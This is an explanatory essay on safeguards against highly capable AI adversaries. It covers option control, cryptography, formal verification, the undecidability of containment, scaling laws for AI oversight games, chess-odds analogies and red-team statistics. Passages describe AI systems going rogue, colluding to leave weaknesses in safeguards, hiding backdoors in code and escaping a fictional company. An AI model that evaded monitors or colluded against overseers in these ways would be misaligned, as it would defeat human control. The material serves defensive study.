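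An AI system with many easy ways to take power is more dangerous than one with a few difficult ways, so blocking some of them can help even if the designer can't block them all. Suppose an AI system values successful rogue behaviour at 1, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.5. It will go rogue if its best plan has more than a 50 per cent chance of success. Blocking a plan with a 90 per cent chance will change its decision if the best remaining plan has a 40 per cent chance, but not if the designer missed a plan with an 80 per cent chance. Blocking some plans therefore helps only if it makes the system's best remaining option worse, and the designer may be unable to tell whether it has. It also helps less if the system places very little value on cooperation. If it valued cooperation at 0.1, a plan with a 40 per cent chance of success would still be attractive.

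Carlsmith also argues that it matters how far ahead a superintelligence is. A system might be much better than people at breaking into computers without being much better than a group of somewhat weaker AI systems defending them. The relevant gap is then between the superintelligence and the defenders as a group, rather than an unaided human designer. Such defenders might list options that people could not, or recognise harmful strategies that people would miss.

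How much AI systems can help designers depends on whether designers can trust them. An AI assistant might deliberately leave a weakness in a safeguard or approve another system's harmful action. Carlsmith thinks some measures might make such collusion harder, but calls relying on untrusted systems for this help extremely dicey, because a superintelligence might also collude in superhuman ways. Trusted help would be much better, and designers might reach it in stages, using people and weaker AI systems to check each new generation.

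For this reason, Carlsmith expects option control to be most useful with earlier systems, whose strategies people can still think of themselves or at least detect. Those systems could do research on making later ones safe. Carlsmith thinks that by the time developers build a superintelligence, they will probably also need a mature science of shaping AI systems' motivations.

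## Safeguards that hold however clever the adversary is

A more capable adversary may have options that nobody listed, so designers want some safeguards that work whatever the adversary thinks of. Ekblom similarly asked which problems stay hard for offenders who know how the defence works. Encryption was one of his examples, and it is a good test case because cryptographers have long assumed that their opponents are clever.

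### Secret keys and public designs

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the sender and receiver share. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a complete description of it, as long as the key stays secret. Users can quickly change a leaked key, but replacing a whole design can take years. Publishing the design also gives outsiders a chance to find its flaws before an enemy does.

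Many other safeguards, such as dummy cameras, depend on offenders not knowing how they work. Ekblom gives the military example of "silver bullets", equipment that a country saves for emergencies because it is less effective once the enemy has seen it. An adversary much cleverer than the designer may work out a secret design from a few observations, but it can't guess a random key from how the designer thinks, because nobody chose the key for a reason.

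No amount of intelligence helps an adversary break a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Suppose an adversary intercepts the letters XQKB. They decrypt to STOP under one key, to MOVE under another, and to every other sequence of four letters under others. Someone who tried every key would get every possible four-letter message, with no way to tell which was sent. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949.

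The one-time pad is inconvenient because the two sides must first exchange a secret key as long as all the messages they will send. Its security also depends on people never using any part of the key twice. In the 1940s the makers of Soviet pads duplicated some pages, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages.

### The value of an extra bit

Most ciphers use a short key for many messages, so an adversary can try one key after another until the result makes sense. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each added bit doubles the work of an exhaustive search. Ekblom cites a 1990s estimate that smart cards could not affordably use more than 10,000 code combinations, which is just over 13 bits. The table assumes an adversary that tests a billion billion keys a second.

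| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 0.07 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

Longer keys suit a designer whose adversary is improving quickly. In the illustrative model of protective life, a designer whose adversary doubled its capability every four months needed a safety margin of nearly 17 million for six and a half years of protection. A cryptographer can provide that margin, which no locksmith could, by adding 24 bits to the key. If the adversary in the table doubled its speed every four months, it would take 16 years to become fast enough to search all 128-bit keys in a fortnight. Another 128 bits would add about 43 years, though physical limits would probably stop the doubling before then.

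All this applies to an adversary that tries keys one by one. A cleverer adversary can do better only by finding a shortcut, such as a mathematical pattern that rules out most of the keys. If the shortcut makes the search a million times faster, the designer can make up for it by adding 20 bits to the key. But if the shortcut takes barely longer on longer keys, no key of practical length is long enough.

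Quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, would provide both kinds of shortcut. Against a good cipher with a shared *n*-bit key, the best known quantum search takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps rather than 2ⁿ, so doubling the key length restores the original security. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on a key over an open line. A large quantum computer would quickly break its most common forms, RSA and elliptic curves, even with much longer keys. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

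### DES and SIKE

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977. IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, kept the reasons for parts of the design secret, so many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique that studies how small differences between messages carry through a cipher. It broke several other ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well.

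Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained why in 1994. The IBM team knew about the technique by 1974 and built DES to withstand it. They kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. For about 16 years, cipher designers outside this circle may have faced adversaries who knew an attack they didn't.

The designers of DES apparently did not anticipate linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. The following year he used it to recover a DES key in 50 days with 12 workstations. His attack was hard to use in practice because it needed an enormous number of messages whose contents he already knew. DES finally failed because its 56-bit key was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search all the keys in about a day. In 1998 the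 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

DES therefore withstood outside experts for about two decades and was finally broken by an attack that everybody had known about from the start. SIKE, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key, failed much more abruptly. It grew out of a 2011 proposal and went through several rounds of public review at NIST, the US standards agency, which kept it as a candidate for further study in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru announced an attack that broke its smallest recommended version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer.

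The attack on SIKE broke even the largest version in less than a day, so longer keys would not have saved it. It exploited extra information that SIKE has to publish for the key exchange to work, and it relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The option that the designers had missed was again a combination of known parts. The difficulty for designers is that SIKE looked about as safe in June 2022 as some systems that have survived.

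### Ciphers that AI has weakened

AI models now find cipher weaknesses that expert reviewers have missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found flaws in cryptographic algorithms themselves. Previously, the model had found only programmers' mistakes in using them.

One attack was on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme that NIST was considering. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key for the smallest version, which was only a challenge for researchers, takes 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts the security of the more serious HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, down from 128. An attack on HAWK-512 therefore takes at least a million times less computation than the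 designers intended, but is still impractical.

The other attack was on AES, the cipher that replaced DES. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, or about 8 to 10 bits, which does not threaten the full cipher. Aumasson suggests that the failure to find anything stronger may be the more important result. That failure is encouraging evidence about AES, though only for adversaries of roughly that model's ability.

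AI agents have also found weaknesses in how designers combine sound components. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, August 2026) describes agents that proposed and tested attacks before a researcher reviewed the results. Eight published constructions failed to meet their stated claims. One was a commitment scheme, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which its owner could open to reveal any message. In each case the flaw was in what had been built on the mathematical assumption that was supposed to guarantee security, rather than in the assumption itself. An adversary can break such a design without solving the hard problem it relies on.

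In November an unreleased Claude model found a new quantum attack on problems about module lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical.

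The discovery is that if designers enlarged each component of these lattices, security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The standards keep each component at a fixed size and add more components to gain strength, so the result does not translate directly into an attack. CIRG expects improvements to the method but does not know whether they will ever make it practical. The model found no better attack on less regular lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for their security.

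Weaknesses in cryptography already in use came to light in December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found them while testing unreleased models. The flaws had always been in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people were confusing these findings with the published work on lattices.

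The companies and the US government have not named the affected algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers from the government's advice that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Neither inference is confirmed, but the companies' plans suggest they take the problem seriously. They had expected to move to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

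A broken cipher can do more damage than a broken lock, because it exposes old secrets as well as new ones. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). If a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years and the hospital needs three years to replace its cipher, the old cipher must remain unbroken for another 13 years.

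Designers can reduce their dependence on any one piece of mathematics by encrypting with two different methods, so that an adversary must break both. If each method has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both do is 1 per cent. CIRG recommends such hybrids, and systems that let their owners replace a broken method quickly. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM protects about 70 per cent of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare, usually combined with an older algorithm, which is generally an elliptic curve of the kind Valsorda suspects. If he is right, much of this traffic may now have only one real layer of protection.

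### Proofs and the systems they describe

Most ciphers are secure only as long as nobody finds a shortcut, since nobody has proved that none exists. In some other areas, designers can prove that a safeguard works. Formal verification means writing down exactly what a system should do and proving, with a computer checking every step, that the system does it. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases someone thought to try, a proof covers every case in its model, including those that only a much cleverer adversary would think of.

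The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs on the same computer separate. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that its 8,700 lines of code behaved as their specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, a program of 10 million lines would need about 23,000 person-years, so designers have mostly reserved the method for small and critical components. AI may greatly reduce the work. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, for example, come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

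A proof applies to a model of the system, so an adversary can exploit whatever the model leaves out. Klein and colleagues, for instance, had to assume that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors that let one program infer another's data from small differences in timing. Proofs that treated the processor as simply carrying out instructions did not cover such leaks.

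The model may also leave out something in the software. In 2005 researchers proved the security of the exchange a device uses to join a protected Wi-Fi network. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could make devices install the same key twice, which undermined the encryption. The proof was correct, but its model did not include when a device installs the key.

Such gaps are common where verified parts meet unverified ones. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating computers. They found 16 bugs in the surrounding code, the specifications and the verification tools, but none in the verified protocols. An adversary trying to get past a verified component would do well to start in the same places, or with the people who run it, since an employee may give away the password.

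Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Martin reports that Lean checked Anthropic's lattice proofs, and that AI models compared the formal statements with the papers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, made the same comparison by hand for OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. He found that the formal statement expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound still disproves the hypothesis. With a safeguard, a similar mismatch between what the designer wanted and what the computer checked could leave a gap.

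### Whether containing a superintelligence is undecidable

Some researchers think proof is hopeless for the hardest case. Alfonseca, Cebrián and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would include a program able to run any program that a universal Turing machine can run, on input that could be as complex as the state of the world. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory.
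2. To contain it strictly, a designer would need a "harm-checker", a procedure that takes any program and any input and always decides correctly whether running them would harm people.
3. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.
4. A harm-checker could decide this. Take any program and add an instruction to do something harmful once it has stopped. If the original program is harmless while it runs, the new one causes harm only if the original stops, so the harm-checker's answer would reveal whether it stops.
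5. Therefore no harm-checker can exist, and no designer can guarantee containment.

The logic from the third step to the fifth is sound. The first step is an idealisation, because real computers have limited memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs on its own for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. A checker could therefore always determine in principle whether the machine stops, but this is no help in practice, because even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

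The second step is much weaker. The proof doesn't depend on the program being intelligent, so it also applies to the small programs that web pages run. Browsers run these programs from strangers without predicting what each will do, and limit what any of them can access. Attackers sometimes escape these restrictions, but they do so by exploiting mistakes in the browser, which Turing's theorem does not make inevitable.

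Designers also don't need a correct answer for every program, because they can refuse to run unverified ones. Suppose developers submit 1,000 programs, of which 990 are harmless, and a checker can prove 400 of them harmless. If the designers run only those 400, none of the 10 harmful programs gets through, but nobody can use the other 590 harmless ones. Turing's theorem implies that a checker that never approves a harmful program will also reject some harmless ones, but it doesn't determine how many. Programmers can reduce that number by writing programs that are easy to verify.

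A proof also does not require simulating everything the program might do, which Alfonseca and colleagues say strict containment requires. If a program contains no instruction that could delete a file and no way to acquire such an instruction, a checker can establish without running the program that it never deletes a file.

The reply succeeds against the theorem, but in practice a designer who wants to refuse whatever might do harm needs a definition of harm precise enough for a computer to check. "Never writes outside this folder" is precise enough, but "never harms anybody" isn't, and nobody has a formal model of the world in which to prove it. An agent that writes only to its own folder can still write something misleading there, and a person may act on it.

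### What usefulness these safeguards cost

Some opportunity-reducing measures can work even against a clever, fast and well-informed adversary. They depend on other conditions, and each requires the designer to give something up.

| Measure | What it depends on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data or connection out of reach | No other route to it | Any work that needs it |
| One-time pad | Random, secret keys that nobody reuses | As much key as there is data |
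| Ordinary encryption | No practical shortcut, and a key out of reach | Managing keys, and replacing weakened ciphers |
| Formally verified separation | A model that matches the real system | Years of work, and a small, simple system |
| Accept only work that a computer can verify | A correct specification and checker | Any task whose results nobody can specify exactly |

Only the first two remain secure against unlimited intelligence and computing power, and even they fail if the designer overlooked another copy of the data or the key. Ordinary encryption relies on the unproven assumption that there is no practical shortcut to breaking it. It's still much more likely to hold than most locks, but the events of December show that this assumption can fail even for systems that experts had trusted for decades.

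In the terms of Clarke's list, all five increase the effort of an offence or reduce its rewards. Someone who steals an encrypted laptop, for example, gets the laptop but not the records on it. Measures that increase risk are harder to make secure in this way, because they depend on somebody recognising an offence.

Encryption protects data only from those who don't need to read it. An AI agent can store or copy a bank's encrypted customer records and learn almost nothing from them if it doesn't have the key. But to answer customers' questions, the agent will usually have to read some of the records. The bank can still keep the rest encrypted, so the protection depends on how narrowly the bank can define the agent's job.

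Even in cryptography, making a design more efficient can make it easier to attack. The new quantum attack exploits the same regular structure that makes the lattices in NIST's standards fast to use. CIRG says less regular lattices are less efficient but may offer fewer avenues for attack, and it urges standards bodies to approve more varied designs even if that means some loss of speed. Switching ciphers later is also expensive because, as Sabin notes, some equipment has its cryptography built in for its whole working life, so its owners may have to replace the equipment itself.

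Accepting only verifiable work is the safeguard whose effect on usefulness varies most from task to task. It rules out little in mathematics, because Lean can check a proof regardless of who wrote it or why. An AI system limited to submitting formal proofs could still have settled VP ≠ VNP. The same restriction would rule out most office work, because nobody can write a specification that separates a good business plan or a fair reply to a complaint from a bad one.

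## Measured contests between unequal players

Most useful work has no exact specification, so people or weaker AI systems will often have to judge what a more capable system has done. An overseer weaker than its adversary can still win if the rules favour it enough. Researchers have tried to measure how large an advantage the weaker side needs by using games between language models. Chess players have long measured this by taking pieces away from the stronger side.

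### What 400 points means

The Elo rating system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the opponent's rating is *D* points higher, a player's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 400 points lower than the opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. If the rules give the weaker player an advantage worth 400 points, such as an extra piece, the two sides are effectively level and the expected score rises to 50 per cent.

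| Opponent's lead in rating | Expected score on equal terms | Expected score with a 400-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 200 | 24% | 76% |
| 400 | 9% | 50% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% |

A safeguard needs much better odds than the even chance that makes for a good game of chess. To win 99 per cent of the time, a guard needs an effective lead of about 800 rating points. If the adversary is 400 points stronger, the rules would have to give the guard a 1,200-point advantage, or 1,600 points to win 99.9 per cent of the time.

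Extra attempts can be converted into the same units. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use computing power, relies on the fact that ten times as many independent attempts are worth exactly 400 points. If two players are equally good, but one makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the first player will have the best of the eleven attempts ten times out of eleven, or 91 per cent of the time. An adversary that can make ten independent attempts without penalty can therefore cancel out a 400-point advantage in the rules.

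### Four games between guards and adversaries

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which an adversary, called Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and a guard tries to prevent that. Fourteen models took part, though not all played every game. Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model one Elo rating as a guard and another as an adversary. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

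They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some threshold, a player is too weak for extra ability to matter, as with a toddler at chess. Above it, skill rises steadily with ability. In the last phase, called saturation, skill stops rising because the player has nothing left to learn. Players reach saturation early in noughts and crosses. The slope of the middle phase is the number of points a player gains at the game for each extra point of general ability.

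Engels and colleagues checked this pattern on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always reach the next number in the series by choosing a reply that, together with the opponent's move, adds up to 5. The first player can therefore always win by starting with 1. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings were flat at first, then rose, then levelled off once models had found this strategy. The weaker models fitted the pattern less well, possibly because of flaws in the Arena ratings.

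Saturation appeals to designers because an adversary of unlimited intelligence plays a saturated game no better than a competent one. But the guard also needs to be on the side that wins under perfect play. In the counting game, for example, a perfect guard who moves second always loses to a perfect adversary.

The four main games were closer to real oversight, and general ability affected each of them differently.

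| Game | Adversary's role | Guard's role | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A player secretly working against the group | Villagers who have to identify that player | Both improve, guards faster |
| Debate | Two debaters defending opposite answers | A judge who picks the right answer | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer who hides a fault in a program | A reviewer looking for the fault | Both improve, adversaries faster |
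| Wargames | An AI trying to escape from a fictional company | An AI monitor trying to stop it | Guards improve, adversaries hardly change |

Backdoor Code is the worrying case because adversaries gained more than guards from each extra point of general ability. Guards started with an advantage, since even the strongest adversaries won little more than half of their games against the weakest guards, but that advantage would disappear if the trend continued. It is somewhat reassuring that more capable adversaries did better because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely than those of weaker adversaries to get past the guard.

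### Oversight in stages

Engels and colleagues also asked whether a weak guard could oversee a much stronger adversary in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeded, the stronger model would become the trusted guard for the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Adding stages narrows the gap at each one but creates more opportunities to fail. The next table applies their formula to a target adversary 400 points above the first guard in general ability, assuming each point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. The head start is the guard's lead over an adversary of equal general ability.

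| Guard's head start | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% |

In this example, dividing the task helps only when the guard starts ahead. Without a head start, each extra stage makes matters worse.

Engels and colleagues estimated success rates for the four games from the slopes and starting points they had measured, using the best number of stages for each game. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimates were 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 51.7 per cent for Debate, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

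The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Wargames has the lowest rate even though its guards gained more from each increase in ability than its adversaries did. Its guards must have started too far behind for those larger gains to close the gap.

All four rates are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and only 274 points separated the weakest model from the strongest, so they never observed a 400-point gap. They also tested only single stages, and in a real chain a mistake at one stage might make the next more likely to fail.

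Even a good success rate becomes inadequate with repetition. If a developer had to repeat the whole process for each new generation of models, and one failure meant losing control permanently, a 94 per cent success rate in each round would leave less than an even chance of still being in control after 12 rounds.

Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with newer models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) follows up one of them, but tests only whether debate helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's answers more accurately during training. The finding in its title supports the favourable result for judges but doesn't cover the other three games. The best available estimates therefore describe models several generations old.

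### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, the weaker side's advantage can be measured exactly by counting the pieces missing from the stronger side. The gap in ability is also very large. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of about 3,700, more than 800 points above the highest rating any person has achieved.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, whose rating was about 1,100, describes playing Stockfish. By the Elo formula, titotal had less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning on equal terms. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, but when it started without a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one. The blogger concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome.

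The queen turned out to be a much smaller handicap than titotal's experiment suggested. Stockfish's developers had not built it to play without a queen. Volunteers trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically for such games, using a model of how people play so that it could exploit their mistakes. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, with a rating of about 2,400, to break even against it in blitz when it starts without its queen. Blitz players have only a few minutes each for the whole game, which probably explains part of the difference from titotal's result.

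Grandmasters now do worse at smaller handicaps too. titotal mentions one who won about 80 per cent of his games against an earlier program, Komodo, when it played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the specialised version gave the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman the same handicap and won 14 games out of 18, losing two. Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost 14–2 at knight odds. Nakamura then lost 9½–4½ when Leela played without a rook, and was surprised that the larger handicap hadn't helped more.

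In the most recent contest, held in March 2026, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, finished ahead, 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

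People do much better when they have longer to think. In Jerusalem in November 2025, players with an average rating of 2,166 faced Leela, which started without a rook, and had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of about 2,320. In blitz at the same handicap, it had performed at about 2,900 against top grandmasters. The Leela Chess Zero project therefore estimates that the extra time is worth about 600 rating points to a strong player. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so only the human players benefited from the extra time.

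The value of a piece also depends on who has it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to a player near international master level, roughly 600 to one rated 1,800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. This complicates the simple arithmetic, which treats an advantage as worth the same to everybody. For instance, giving a guard full access to an AI system's records helps little if the guard can't interpret them.

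The people who beat these programs usually did so by simplifying the game. titotal took every chance to exchange pieces. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. The winners in Jerusalem also steered for simple endings, while Leela won its games in complicated positions.

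A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, yet eventually beat the chess engine Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. By the end, Leela had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one. A guard may likewise be able to check each option of an adversary that has few left.

Casual games probably exaggerate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and that many copy Leela's fast play. Cash prizes in Jerusalem and in the 2026 challenge gave players a reason to play more carefully.

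### Choosing a contest

Engels and colleagues recommend contests in which guards start ahead of adversaries of equal general ability, and in which extra ability helps guards a lot and adversaries very little.

A short formula shows how these combine. Let *m* be the points that a guard gains in the contest for each general point, and *k* the points that an adversary gains. If the guard begins with a head start *S*, the adversary is *G* general points ahead, and both sides have since improved by *x* general points, the guard's lead is:

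*S* − *kG* + (*m* − *k*)*x*

When *k* is zero, the capability gap drops out of the formula. When *m* is greater than *k*, general progress in AI favours the guard, provided the guard's side keeps up.

Suppose the adversary is 400 points ahead. In the first contest, *m* is 1, *k* is 0.5 and the head start is 200. In the second, *m* is 0.5, *k* is 1 and the head start is 400. Both give the guard a 50 per cent chance today. Once both sides have improved by 400 points, the guard's chance is 76 per cent in the first contest and 24 per cent in the second, because the larger head start no longer makes up for *m* being smaller than *k*.

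A designer can sometimes set the terms of the contest in the guard's favor. If a decision isn't urgent, the designer can give the guard much longer to examine an action than the adversary had to prepare it. The designer can also divide a large task into parts simple enough to check. Both methods take time, and some tasks don't divide neatly.

Slopes can change, however, if the adversary prepares for a particular contest. A designer who had tested only Stockfish would have concluded that an extra queen was enough for an amateur. The adversaries in the oversight games were general-purpose models told to play a part, so their flat results in Wargames may show a lack of practice rather than a limit on what ability can achieve. Engels and colleagues say that models trained as adversaries would make a more realistic test, but the companies that owned many of the models did not allow them to be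 retrained.

### Where games differ from real adversaries

A chess program can't put its queen back on the board, but an adversary outside a game may have an option nobody listed, and ratings earned within the rules don't measure its skill at finding one. titotal similarly argues that secret information, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict, though the other side's advantage in resources could also be far larger than a queen. One reader replied that an intelligent adversary would not reveal that there was a conflict until it was sure of winning, whereas a chess player always knows when the game has started.

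Role-play is a weak test for a different reason. In Wargames, both sides listed the actions they would take, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated what happened and decided whether the AI had escaped. Describing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so a win doesn't show that the adversary could actually escape. A loss isn't very reassuring either, because the decision may reflect what makes a plausible story. Engels and colleagues tested whether more capable adversaries would do better under stricter rules, but the results hardly changed.

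A general score is also a doubtful predictor of skill at attack or defence. Chatbot Arena votes partly measure how pleasant an answer is to read. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors and found that they fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy. The shortfall had no detectable relationship with general capability, though nine models are too few to reveal any but a large effect. But the task was simple enough for a 20-line program to achieve the best possible accuracy, and giving seven of the models a procedure to follow raised their average accuracy from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent.

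## What a clean red-team result can show

If a red team attacks a safeguard hundreds of times and never gets through, the result is encouraging, but the safeguard could still fail. Doctors have the same difficulty with a new operation that has gone well every time, and statisticians have given them a simple rule for it.

### No failures in *n* attempts

Suppose each attempt on a safeguard has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", 300 attempts with no successes give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the success rate, and 3,000 give a bound of about 0.1 per cent.

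James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No patient in any of the series lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on this risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest.

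The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much difference those earlier beliefs can make. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up better on scans. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent, 12 times the standard agent's rate. But a doctor who expected the two agents to be similar could reasonably be 95 per cent sure that the new one's rate was below 0.11 per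 cent. Other starting beliefs, including several that statisticians regard as neutral, give very different answers. A safeguard designer can draw on experience with earlier AI systems in the same way, but only if the new system attacks safeguards much as the earlier ones did.

The upper bound can also be the less cautious figure. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound for the false-alarm rate put her chance of having the disorder at about 2 per cent, while Winkler and colleagues' best estimate put it at about 5 per cent. Similarly, a designer who uses the upper bound for a monitor that has never raised a false alarm will be too quick to dismiss its first real alarm.

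### How far a clean result should change a designer's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, mostly discusses tests in which evaluators send an AI model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The same arithmetic applies to attempts on a safeguard. Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from such a test:

- There are enough attempts to tell a real difference from chance.
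- The attempts are representative of what the system will face in use.
- Passing reflects a general strength, and not just familiarity with the items in the test.

To see what the first condition requires, suppose a safeguard is either weak, failing in 0.1 per cent of attempts, or strong, failing in 0.05 per cent. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 items. The chance of 520 clean attempts is 59 per cent if the safeguard is weak and 77 per cent if it is strong. The ratio of the first figure to the second, 0.77, is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a clean result should change the odds that the safeguard is weak. A designer who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that it is weak at 44 per cent, only slightly below the starting 50 per cent. Comparing the weak safeguard with a perfect one would not help much, since the ratio would still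 be 0.59.

The next table gives Kaur's figures for how many clean attempts a designer would need. In each row, the strong safeguard fails half as often as the weak one.

| Failure rate if weak | To halve the odds that it is weak | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
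| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

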